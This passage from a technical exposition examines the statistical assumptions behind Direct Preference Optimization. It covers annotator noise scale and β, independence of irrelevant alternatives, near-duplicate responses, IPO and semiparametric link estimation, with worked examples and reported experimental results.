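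Setting β to 0.5 in the second case would restore (0.88, 0.12). But a 73% share is equally consistent with Δu = 1 and s = 1. If those are the true values, a developer who wants a penalty of one unit of utility should keep β at 1 and accept (0.73, 0.27). The developer cannot tell from the choices which value of β is right.

When annotators are noisier, s is larger and the policy moves less. With few records this can be prudent, because the estimated gap is uncertain. But the policy still moves less with unlimited data, when the ratio Δu / s is known exactly.

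The ranking of responses to a prompt doesn't depend on the unit of reward, and neither do ratios of reward gaps, provided that the noise scale is the same throughout. Economists use such ratios to convert utility into money, dividing by the coefficient on price so that the noise scale cancels. Preference data for language models rarely include prices, but other features, such as length, can take their place. If a fitted reward rises by 0.6 for a correct citation and falls by 0.2 for every hundred extra words, a correct citation offsets 300 extra words at any noise scale.

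### When tuning β is enough

If the noise scale s is unknown but the same for every prompt and annotator, the developer can usually work around it by trying a range of values for β. Doubling s and halving β gives the same policy, so the range produces the same set of policies whatever s is. In one experiment, *Direct Preference Optimization* ran DPO with β between 0.05 and 5 and plotted reward against KL divergence. If the choices had a different noise scale, each point on the curve would correspond to a different β, but exact solutions would trace the same curve.

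A developer can also set a limit on the average divergence from the reference policy and let that limit determine β. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) defines the target as the policy with the highest average reward within such a limit, and its method also allows for an unknown link function. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number then doesn't change the target. In the example above, a KL limit of 0.33 selects (0.88, 0.12) both when s = 1, where β = 1, and when s = 2, where β = 0.5.

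We can directly limit how far the policy may move instead of relying on an unknown exchange rate between reward and movement. We still don't know whether a larger move would be worthwhile, and the pairwise choices can't determine what the limit should be.

Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying a reward by a constant is equivalent to dividing β by it, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can produce different policies. Subtracting a length bias from a reward typically changes both its overall spread and its dependence on length. A developer who compares the policies from before and after the subtraction at the same β will see the effects of both changes. Comparing them at the same divergence from the reference policy removes the effect of an overall change in scale.

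### When the noise varies

Neither method works if the noise scale differs between prompts. Suppose that two equally common prompts each have a good and a bad response, with Δu = 2, and that the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. Annotators find the first prompt clear (s = 1) and the second confusing (s = 2). With β = 1, DPO gives the good response a probability of 0.88 for the first prompt and 0.73 for the second. The average KL divergence is 0.22. At that same average divergence, a policy would get the highest average utility by giving the good response a probability of about 0.82 for both prompts.

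The loss here is small, with an average probability of a good response of 0.81 instead of 0.82, but it grows with the difference in noise. With scales of 0.5 and 4, the average is 0.80 under DPO, against 0.875 for the best policy at the same divergence. Changing β does not correct the imbalance, because it shifts the policy on both prompts together. The scaling that Kallus's budget absorbs is also a single factor for all prompts.

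The same problem occurs when different groups of annotators judge different prompts. If careful specialists judge the medical answers and hurried generalists judge the legal ones, DPO will change the medical answers more, even if the differences in quality are equally large in both fields.

Economists have tried to estimate such differences in noise. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, cite models, including one by Swait and Louviere from 1993, that tie the noise scale to measured features of the respondent or the choice task. If two groups have the same preferences, the ratio of their fitted coefficients determines the ratio of their noise scales.

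Analysts can easily be wrong to assume that two groups have the same preferences. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated 5,000 datasets in which one group had real preferences and the other chose at random. An analyst who lets the noise scale differ between the groups can wrongly conclude that they share the same preferences, because random choices look just like those preferences with a lot of noise. The reported coefficients also depend on which group's scale the analyst sets to 1. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting each group's scale and rescaling each group's preferences.

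Separating noise from preference is even harder when the noise scale varies between individuals for no recorded reason. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* reports the view that much of the apparent variation in taste is a difference in noise, and fits a model with both kinds of variation to ten datasets. Hess and Rose object that the choices determine only each person's preference weights divided by that person's noise scale. A model that lets these scaled weights vary between people and correlate with one another already covers both kinds of variation, so any improvement in fit comes from a more flexible distribution of the scaled weights.

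Suppose one annotator's fitted weights are 1 for brevity and 2 for accuracy, and another's are 0.5 and 1. The second annotator may be twice as noisy or may care half as much about both. If the second annotator's weights were 0.5 and 2, noise alone could not explain the difference, because the ratio of the weights would differ between the two annotators.

### Using strength ratings to find the scale

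Some datasets record how strongly an annotator prefers the chosen response. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, ask whether these ratings can supply the missing unit. They give each prompt its own noise scale, s(x), so that

P(a over b) = σ((u(x, a) − u(x, b)) / s(x)).

They then convert each strength rating, from 1 to 3, into a margin that the reward gap should exceed. In their main version, the loss for each pair is −log σ(score), where

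score = (reward gap − margin) / s(x).

The margin is a known number in the same units as the reward, so it could in principle determine s(x). Khorasani and colleagues assume the scores are known and prove that they determine the scale if and only if you cannot assign one number to each response so that every margin equals the difference between two of these numbers.

Three responses are enough to show how this works. Suppose the true scale is 2 and every margin is 1.

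| Pair | Reward gap | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b over c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a over c | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first two gaps must add up to the third, so adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the gaps. This leaves −(1 + 1 − 1) / s = −0.5, so s = 2.

Now suppose the margin for a over c is 2. The scores become 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the same calculation gives zero whatever s is. A scale of 1 with gaps of 1.5, 1 and 2.5 produces identical scores. The scale can therefore be recovered only when the strength ratings fail to add up, because a change in the rewards can account for ratings that add up perfectly.

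A single pair with one margin never meets the condition. If the margin is 1 and the score is 0.5, the gap and the scale could both be 2, or the gap could be 1.5 and the scale 1. Most prompts in the two datasets that Khorasani and colleagues used have only one pair. In their training data, none of the 6,765 prompts from HelpSteer2 meets the condition, and 12 of the 22,756 from HelpSteer3 do. These counts leave out one record in each dataset that compares a response with itself. Asking more annotators about the same pair doesn't by itself help, but different margins for that pair would meet the condition.

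Even for those 12 prompts, the result does not provide an estimate, because annotators supply choices and ratings, not scores. It also requires margins in units of utility. If "much better" means "better by three times my usual uncertainty", the margin belongs outside the division, as in a second version that Khorasani and colleagues tested:

score = reward gap / s(x) − margin.

Here the gap and the scale appear only as a ratio, so the margin reveals nothing about either one separately.

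### The practical method and its results

Khorasani and colleagues could not estimate a scale for each prompt, so they pooled information across prompts. They divided the prompts into five groups and trained five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups. They used each policy to calculate implicit reward gaps for the group it had not seen and compared those gaps with the margins. They then trained a small network to predict a scale from features of the prompt. Gaps above the margin lowered the scale, and gaps below it raised the scale. Each scale had to stay between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of one across prompts. They trained the final policy with these scales fixed.

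The most successful version also uses length-normalized log ratios. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on HelpSteer3 with each method, beat the same model trained with ordinary DPO. Ties count as half a win. Another model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, judged the responses.

| Method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margins, constant scale | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margins, learned scale | 59.4% | 55.8% |
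| Margins and length normalization, constant scale | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margins and length normalization, learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The 800 prompts are the better test, because Khorasani and colleagues selected the winning version while evaluating on the 400. The learned scale adds only about one percentage point without length normalization, well within sampling error, but the gain is almost nine points with it. On the public AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4.1 judged each answer against one from GPT-4-Turbo, the learned scale with length normalization had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, compared with 17.8% for a constant scale and 16.4% for ordinary DPO.

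The learned scale therefore seems useful, at least when combined with length normalization. However, the main results come from a single random seed, and the method needs five extra training runs.

### What the fitted scale does not measure

A high fitted scale means that the auxiliary policies' reward gaps tended to fall short of the margins for prompts with similar features. Noisy annotation could cause this, but so could a difficult task, an unclear request or an error in an auxiliary policy.

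Response length can also affect the scale. Khorasani and colleagues construct two prompts that have the same margins, average response length and reward gap per token, and differ only in how much their response lengths vary. Without length normalization, the prompt with more varied lengths gets the higher scale.

The fitting procedure can even create differences in scale where the data have none. In another of their examples, two prompts have one comparison each, and the reward gap exceeds the margin by 0.55 in both. Equal scales are not a local optimum, so fitting drives the two scales apart. Variation in the learned scale is therefore not evidence that the noise varies.

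The strength ratings carry information. Khorasani and colleagues held out one HelpSteer3 annotator at a time, keeping only cases where all the others preferred the same response. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and every time when it was higher. But a strong rating may reflect a large difference in utility or an ordinary difference with little noise, and we cannot tell which from agreement rates.

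Collecting more judgements of the same pairs would only make the estimated ratio of gap to noise more precise. Hess and Rose allow that a separate measurement, modelled jointly with the choices, can separate the gap from the noise. For example, annotators could record how many minutes of editing each response would need to be usable. Suppose two kinds of prompt both have 73% splits, but the responses differ by ten minutes of editing in the first kind and by two in the second. If a minute is worth the same in both, the first kind has five times as much noise, and a developer could reduce β for those prompts accordingly.

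## Testing independence of irrelevant alternatives

The logit formula covers choices among any number of options, but DPO data contain only pairs. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) connects the two. In Luce's version, the odds between options a and b are the same in any two sets S and T that contain both:

P(a | S) / P(b | S) = P(a | T) / P(b | T).

The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails when two options are nearly identical. Blavatskyy (2023) gives the best-known form of the objection. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the other half. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. The commuter should still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses, so the odds of the car against the blue bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1. IIA keeps these odds at 1:1, so with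 the two buses equally likely, adding the red bus would cut driving from half of all trips to a third.

### Two conditions with one name

Social choice theory, which studies voting rules, has a different condition of the same name, due to Kenneth Arrow. It requires that when a rule combines individual rankings into a collective one, the collective ranking of a and b depends only on how individuals rank a against b.

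*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) explains that ranking models on an AI leaderboard by average win rate can reverse the order of two models when a third is added. Counting the tasks on which one model beats the other avoids this, because the count involves only those two models.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can refer to Luce's condition on how people choose or Arrow's condition on how a rule combines their preferences. Annotators can all satisfy Luce's condition while the reward fitted to their choices violates Arrow's, as an example below shows. From here on, IIA means Luce's condition.

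### What pairs can test

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of Debreu's objection for text. In its example, the three possible responses are "dog", "cat" and "feline", each a guess at a person's favourite pet. Half of all people prefer dogs, and nobody cares whether the response is "cat" or "feline". The table compares this population with a logit model that gives all three responses the same reward.

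| Responses shown | Logit model | Dog lovers and cat lovers |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| dog, feline | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| cat, feline | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| dog, cat, feline | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

Pairwise choices cannot distinguish the two accounts. They differ in the last row, which DPO data never include. IIA concerns whether the odds between two options change when other options are added, so no number of pairwise choices can establish it.

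Pairs can test a weaker property. According to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Luce's own characterization of the logit formula requires data on every possible set of options, while a later one by Luce and Suppes, the product rule, covers pairs. In logarithms, the product rule is the additivity of log-odds. Write L(a, b) for the log-odds of choosing a over b. For any three responses,

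L(a, b) + L(b, c) = L(a, c).

If annotators compare every pair of responses, and every triangle of responses satisfies this equation, then some Bradley–Terry reward reproduces all the pairwise probabilities. The pet example satisfies the equation because all its log-odds are zero, but it still violates IIA.

If the comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt, the number of independent checks is the number of distinct pairs compared, minus the number of responses, plus one. Comparing every pair among three responses gives one check, and comparing every pair among five gives six. Most preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, which gives no checks, so they contain no direct test of additivity.

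DPO uses pairwise choices to train a policy over every possible response. If β is 1 and the reference policy makes all responses equally likely, the trained policy's probabilities match the logit model's predictions for annotators who see every response at once. Interpreting the policy as a forecast of those annotators' choices requires independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The policy can be optimal for the penalized objective without IIA, but only if a response's reward doesn't depend on which other responses are available. Pairwise choices cannot test either assumption.

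### A triangle that fails

Suppose half the annotators have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for responses a, b and c, and the other half are indifferent and choose at random. Averaging the two groups gives the following probabilities.

| Pair | First half | Indifferent half | All annotators | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.690 | 0.80 |
| b over c | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.690 | 0.80 |
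| a over c | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.741 | 1.05 |

Additivity predicts log-odds of 1.60 for a over c, or a probability of 0.833, but the actual probability is 0.741. Additivity holds for each annotator's choices and fails only when they are averaged across annotators. The majority ranks the responses consistently, so a search for cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, would not detect this failure.

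If the three pairs are equally common, the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities are 0.652, 0.652 and 0.779. The model gets the ranking right but underestimates the two smaller gaps and overestimates the largest.

A failure of this size is easy to miss. With 100 judgements of each pair, the discrepancy of 0.55 in log-odds has a standard error of 0.38. Detecting it at the 5% level with 80% probability takes about 375 judgements of each pair. Even then, the cause remains uncertain, because a single reward function with values 4, 2 and 0 gives exactly the same three probabilities if a quarter of the labels are flipped at random.

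*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies the same discrepancy, which it calls the cycle sum. It proves that, for rewards within certain bounds, a nonzero cycle sum makes some minimum amount of misfit unavoidable, and it extends the result to DPO. A larger model does not remove this minimum. A reward model that represents two responses identically must give them the same score, so it loses information but has fewer inconsistent triangles to fit. Richer features recover the information but add triangles that no reward can fit. In experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbots, the total misfit was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

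### Similar responses and correlated noise

Debreu's buses share whatever makes a commuter like or dislike buses on a given day, so their random terms in a random utility model are correlated. When a person compares the two buses, the shared part cancels and less noise remains. If the correlation is ρ and both terms have the same variance, the standard deviation of the difference is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent terms. In pairwise data, similarity therefore looks like a noise scale specific to the pair.

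The nested logit model groups similar options into nests and has a parameter λ between 0 and 1. For two options in the same nest, the log-odds of choosing one over the other are their difference in utility divided by λ. If one of the options is outside the nest, the log-odds are just the difference in utility.

Suppose a and b are two versions of the same essay, c is a different essay, and their utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively. If λ = 0.5, the log-odds are 1 for a over b, 0.5 for b over c, and 1 for a over c. If the log-odds were additive, the last value would be 1.5. Annotators who disagree about which approach to the essay is better can still agree that one version has a mistake, and DPO treats their agreement as a large difference in quality.

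If the two versions are equally good, their log-odds are zero for any λ, so the triangle passes the test. IIA fails most badly for near-perfect substitutes of equal quality, and testing triangles of pairs cannot detect this failure.

### Perverse incentives with longer lists

Xu and colleagues show what can go wrong when annotators choose from more than two responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and everyone is indifferent between responses of the same kind. Annotators see two responses of the popular kind, A1 and A2, and one of the other kind, B. They choose A1 30% of the time, A2 30% and B 40%. A logit model fitted to these choices gives B the highest reward, by log(4/3) = 0.29. If annotators see only A1 and B, they choose A1 60% of the time, and A1's fitted reward is 0.41 higher than B's.

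The incentive is perverse because a reference policy that often produces the popular kind puts many responses of that kind in the same list, where they split its supporters' choices. When the paper's reward model can distinguish only the two kinds, it favours the popular kind only if that kind's share of supporters exceeds its average share of the responses in lists that contain both kinds. With lists of two, this threshold is always one half, so the majority wins. With lists of four and a reference policy that produces the popular kind 80% of the time, the threshold is 66%, so the popular kind loses if 60% of people support it.

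In the paper's simulations, both DPO and training with an explicit reward model almost always generated the unpopular kind when the lists were long enough. The set-up exaggerates the damage because it weakens the KL penalty as the dataset grows, so even a small error in the reward eventually determines the whole policy. With a fixed β of 1, the error in the three-response example would multiply the odds of B against A1 by 4/3 instead of 2/3.

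Xu and colleagues also tested reward models on answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and was told to prefer informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones otherwise. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time whether the list had one GPT-4 answer or three. A reward model trained on pairs correctly predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs, but one trained on lists of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer predicted fewer than half. In those lists, the GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, less than the 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. Xu and colleagues present results only for this prompt but report similar results for others.

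### How far DPO is exposed

Synonyms affect standard DPO less than these results might suggest. Suppose the reference policy answers "dog" half the time and "cat" and "feline" a quarter of the time each. If all the rewards are equal, the optimal policy is the reference policy, which already splits the probability of a cat answer between the two synonyms. If 60% of people prefer dogs, the reward inferred from pairwise choices is 0.41 higher for "dog" than for either synonym. With β = 1, the trained policy then answers "dog" with probability 0.6 and each synonym with probability 0.2. Adding ten more synonyms would not change the probability of "dog" if the reference policy gave all the cat answers the same total probability as before.

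This protection comes from dividing by the reference policy's probabilities. Xu and colleagues contrast this with inclusive learning, which uses a response's log-probability itself as the reward. If 60% of people prefer one of two kinds of response, inclusive learning with plenty of data makes each response of the popular kind 1.5 times as likely as each of the other kind. With 10 popular responses and 100 unpopular ones, the popular kind gets a total probability of only 15/115, or 13%, even though the data are pairwise choices. Long answers can be reworded in more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers. A variant of DPO without the reference policy could have the same problem.

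In standard DPO, synonyms can do harm only by distorting the fitted rewards. This can happen, for example, when a developer asks annotators for the best of several responses and then pairs it with each of the others. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a choice from a list into pairs could make training more robust, but this conversion doesn't help. In the example with A1, A2 and B, it would produce four records of B beating A1 for every three of A1 beating B, the same misleading odds as before. These pairs would pass every triangle test, because all the odds come from shares of a single list. Asking for a full ranking would avoid this problem, since 60% of annotators would put both A1 and A2 above B.

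### Near-duplicate responses

Near-duplicate responses in the dataset can change the fitted reward even when annotators see only pairs. If no Bradley–Terry reward fits every pair exactly, the fitted reward depends on how often each pair appears, and copying a response changes those frequencies.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, construct an example in which 40% of annotators rank the responses a > b > c, 30% rank them b > c > a, and 30% rank them c > a > b. Each group follows a Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 2.3 between adjacent responses in its ranking. The table shows how often each response wins, and its average win rate against the others before and after the developer adds an exact copy of c.

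| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average, no copy | Average, with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 64% | 45% | 54.5% | 51.4% |
| b | 36% | – | 64% | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| c | 55% | 36% | – | 45.5% | 47.0% |

When annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses in the same order as their average win rates. Adding the copy of c therefore moves b above a, because b usually beats c and is now compared with both c and its copy. No annotator's opinion has changed. The fitted ranking of a and b thus violates Arrow's condition even though every annotator satisfies Luce's.

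The fitted gap changes from about 0.12 in favour of a to about 0.10 in favour of b. This has little effect on the policy if β is 1. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy makes a and b equally likely, the odds change from 3.3:1 in favour of a to 2.7:1 in favour of b.

Procaccia and colleagues also ran a case study in which GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated annotators who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates to the data changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. They caution that the study doesn't show how common the problem is, and real descriptions of Paris may not fall into such separate groups.

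To remedy this, Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight and multiply the loss for each pair by the weights of both responses. A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Two near-duplicates therefore split the weight that one of them would have had alone, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close enough copy then changes the rewards only slightly. In the Paris study, the weighted rewards barely changed.

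A developer could multiply the DPO loss by the same weights, but would have to decide how to measure distance between texts and what the space of possible responses is. Weighting every region of that space equally may also be the wrong aim. If the data contains many similar responses because the model often writes that way, the developer may want them to count for more.

Near-duplicates can cause a different problem when the reward model is too simple. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that such a model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. If the two responses are almost identical in the features the model uses, ranking them in the wrong order barely increases the loss, and the many comparisons on which annotators disagree determine the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen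 with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with small neural networks of a fixed width and bounded parameters. It cannot happen when each response has its own reward and the set of comparisons is complete. Language models are much more flexible than the networks in the proof, but they also share parameters across responses, so it is worth checking whether the implicit reward ranks responses correctly when annotators are unanimous.

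### The Hausman–McFadden test

Economists usually have data on choices among three or more options, so they can test IIA directly. The standard method comes from *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1981).

1. Fit a logit model to choices from the full set of options, giving coefficients θ_C.
2. Remove one or more options, keep only the people who chose one of the rest, and fit the model again, giving θ_A.
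3. Calculate T = (θ_A − θ_C)′ [cov(θ_A) − cov(θ_C)]⁻¹ (θ_A − θ_C), using the coefficients that appear in both fits.

If IIA holds and the model is otherwise correct, both fits estimate the same coefficients, and T follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. A large T is evidence against the model.

Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 households with an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. When they removed the option of having no dryer, the coefficient on operating cost went from −0.013 to −0.036. T was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, which rejects the model at the 1% level. They stress that a rejection may mean that IIA fails, that the model uses the wrong explanatory variables, or both. T can be negative in small samples.

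The test cannot be run on DPO data, because removing one response from a pair leaves nothing to choose between. Choices among three responses would allow the test, but only if the reward depends on shared features such as length or accuracy. If each response has its own reward, the log-odds of a over b equal the log of the ratio of their counts in both fits, so T is zero whatever people's preferences are.

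A developer can avoid this limitation by showing different lists to different annotators. In the pet example, one random group would choose between "dog" and "cat", and another would choose among "dog", "cat" and "feline". Under IIA, the odds of "dog" against "cat" are the same in both groups. If cat lovers divide evenly between the synonyms, the odds are twice as high in the second group. With about 165 annotators in each group, a test at the 5% level would detect this difference 80% of the time. With real responses, the third option would be a paraphrase of one of the other two.

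### Models that relax the restrictions

Hausman and McFadden also fitted a nested logit model with the two dryers in one nest. They estimated λ at 0.36 (standard error 0.12), well below 1, the value at which the nested model becomes an ordinary logit.

For preference data, a developer could treat paraphrases, or answers that take the same approach, as a nest. If the nests are known and all annotators share the same utilities, the developer can determine λ from pairs. In the essay example, comparisons with c show that a and b differ by 0.5 in utility, while the log-odds between a and b are 1, so λ is 0.5. This method can't determine λ when the versions are equally good. To use λ in DPO, the developer only has to divide the gap in implicit reward by λ inside the loss for pairs from the same nest. The term β log Z(x) still cancels.

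Choosing the nests is harder, because a good fit is no evidence that they are right. With λ = 0.31, a nested logit fits the failing triangle with the indifferent annotators exactly when a and b share a nest, and also when b and c do, although neither pair has correlated noise. Hausman and McFadden found something similar when they deliberately put gas dryers and no dryer in the same nest. One of their tests rejected the ordinary logit even more strongly than with the sensible nest.

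Mixed logit lets rewards vary between people and averages the resulting choice probabilities. The population's choices can therefore violate IIA even though each person's choices satisfy it. The model would describe the indifferent annotators correctly, but estimating the distribution of rewards requires more than ordinary preference data.

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop additivity by giving each response a vector instead of a single score. With two-dimensional vectors v and w, the log-odds of the first response over the second are v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. If the second coordinate is 1 for every response, this reduces to Bradley–Terry, with the first coordinate as the reward. Otherwise, the model can represent cycles. In their tests, it predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. But the usual derivation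 of DPO does not apply without a single reward for each response, so Zhang and colleagues train the policy on the model's predicted pairwise scores instead. The model also gives no predictions for choices among three or more responses, so the paper relaxes additivity but does not test IIA.

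## Allowing for noisy and mistaken choices

DPO estimates the reward gap between two responses from how often the worse one wins, so it learns less from an annotator whose choices never vary than from one whose choices sometimes do. If response a always beats b and b always beats c, the choices show the ranking but not the size of the gaps. If a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time, the logistic link gives gaps of 1.10 and 2.20.

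Large gaps are hard to measure because the weaker response rarely wins. With 100 judgements of a pair, the standard error of the gap rises from 0.23 at a 75% win rate to 1.0 at 99%. At 99%, the weaker response never wins in more than a third of such samples, and the estimated gap is then infinite.

### Choices that never vary

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) showed that if annotators always prefer a to b, DPO's KL penalty has no effect on the final odds of b against a. No finite reward gap gives a preference probability of exactly one, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of b against a by exp(−gap/β), which goes to zero as the gap grows, for any β.

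Small samples cause the same problem even when the true preference is moderate. If annotators prefer response a 80% of the time, three judgements will all favour a about half the time. With one judgement per pair, the observed share favouring a is always zero or one. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) gives the standard condition for finite scores: for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group must beat an item in the other. A prompt with one pair and one judgement never meets this condition.

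In practice, the gap stays finite for two reasons. Prompts share parameters, so a choice on one prompt can contradict a choice on another, although a large network may be able to fit both. Developers also stop training after a limited number of steps, so the gap depends on the learning rate and the stopping point as well as on β. Im and Li analyse this finite-step case in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* because models are trained this way in practice.

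An explicit reward model has the same infinite optimum, but developers usually regularize the model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the resulting underfitting keeps the final policy close to the reference policy, and that DPO loses this protection.

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds in DPO's objective with the choice probability itself. Raising a win rate from 98% to 99% adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 50% to 67%, whereas it adds only one percentage point to the probability. Write h for the difference between the two responses' log ratios, log(π / π_ref), with the chosen response first. The IPO loss for one record is

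(h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is the weight on the KL penalty. If a wins with probability p, the loss is lowest when the difference for a over b is (2p − 1)/(2τ). Even if a always wins, this is only 1/(2τ). With τ = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the trained policy is (0.62, 0.38), while DPO tends to (1, 0) for every β.

IPO's log ratios are proportional to differences in win rates and no longer estimate reward gaps. A response that wins 99% of the time therefore gets about twice the log-ratio difference of one that wins 75% of the time, instead of 4.2 times under the logistic link. With more than two responses, the target is each response's average win rate, or Borda count. Like DPO, IPO leaves the probabilities of uncompared responses undetermined, as Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*.

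### Estimating preferences without a known link

Economists have studied a different response for decades, which is to keep the reward gap but not assume a logistic link. Kallus connects their work to DPO.

Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, from 1975, assumes only that the better option wins more than half the time, so the noise scale can differ between prompts. It chooses the parameters that correctly predict the winner in the most records. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, varied enough data determine the weights up to a common scale. When the reward is flexible, this assumption can't distinguish between reward functions that agree on which response is better in every pair but disagree on by how much. Halving the estimator's error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary logit.

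Stephen Cosslett (1983) assumed that a single link applies to every record and never decreases, but made no other assumption about its shape. A pair with a 90% split must then have a larger gap than a pair with a 75% split, so the choices again contain information about size. Cosslett maximized the likelihood over the link and the weights together. Roger Klein and Richard Spady (1993) instead used a smooth estimate of the link, and achieved the best precision possible when the link is unknown.

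### The single-index result

Kallus assumes that the language model can represent the target, which is the best policy π* within a fixed KL limit. As in the derivation of DPO, the prompt-specific term cancels, so the reward gap between responses a and b to prompt x is β* · (h(x, a) − h(x, b)), where h is log(π* / π_ref) and the KL limit sets β*. If Φ is the unknown link function, the probability of choosing a over b is Φ(β* · (h(x, a) − h(x, b))). Since Φ is unknown, we can define Ψ(t) = Φ(β* · t) and write this probability as Ψ(h(x, a) − h(x, b)), where Ψ is also an unknown increasing function.

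Economists call this a single-index model because the prompt and responses affect the choice only through one number. DPO is the special case in which Ψ is logistic.

With two responses, a 75% split is compatible with any positive gap. A third response helps because gaps add up. In the triangle from the test of additivity, a beats b 69.0% of the time, b beats c 69.0% of the time and a beats c 74.1% of the time. The first two splits are equal, so the gap between a and b equals the gap between b and c, and the gap between a and c is twice as large. No Bradley–Terry reward fits these rates, but they do fit a link that gives 69.0% for a gap of one unit and 74.1% for a gap of two.

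Three responses alone are often not enough to show how much larger one gap in preference is than another. If a beat b 80% of the time and b beat c 70% of the time, the choices would show only that the gap between a and b is larger than the gap between b and c.

Kallus proves that enough variety removes this freedom. If two accounts of the gaps predict the same choices under suitable links, the gaps in one are an increasing function m of the gaps in the other. Gaps add up in both accounts, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). The only increasing functions with this property multiply by a constant, and the KL limit makes the constant irrelevant to the policy.

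The proof requires that for any gap u and any small gap v, some prompt has three responses separated by those gaps, and that all three pairs could have appeared in the data. This restricts how the developer draws pairs. A dataset with one pair per prompt can meet the requirement, because the prompts share a policy. But the proof fails if the noise scale varies between prompts, because the same link then doesn't apply to all of them.

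### Three ways to train with an unknown link

Profiled semiparametric preference optimization (PSPO) follows Cosslett. For a given policy, it sorts the records by predicted gap and finds the non-decreasing link that best fits the choices. To do this, it merges neighbouring records wherever their win rates are out of order. It then holds the link fixed, adjusts the policy, and repeats. Yamasaki's isotonic Bradley–Terry model uses a similar alternating procedure for football, baseball and tennis results.

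Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) follows Klein and Spady. It estimates the link at each gap by averaging the choices in records with similar gaps. A small error in this estimate has only a second-order effect on the policy. The method cannot distinguish a reward from its negative, so the developer has to set the sign after training by checking that larger gaps go with more wins.

Ranking SPO (RSPO) avoids estimating the link by checking whether the policy predicts larger gaps for records in which a given response won than for records in which it lost. The practical version, pairs-of-pairs DPO, is a small change to the DPO loss. Let s_i be the difference in log ratios for record i, with the chosen response first. With β = 1, DPO averages log(1 + exp(−s_i)) over records, and the new loss averages log(1 + exp(−s_i − s_j)) over pairs of records. The new loss still contains a logistic function, so Kallus's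 convergence proof for exact ranking does not cover it.

Kallus first compared the methods in a simulation with ten responses per prompt and 1,000 choices. The true link was the average of two logistic curves, which Kallus shifted apart by varying amounts. At the largest shift, a gap of 1 wins 56% of the time and a gap of 2 wins 94% of the time. The logistic link converts these rates into log-odds of 0.24 and 2.76, so DPO would treat the second gap as more than 11 times as large as the first. Over 1,000 runs, all the methods did well when the link was logistic. As the shift grew, average reward fell for DPO and pairs-of-pairs DPO but stayed roughly level for PSPO. OSPO had the highest average reward throughout.

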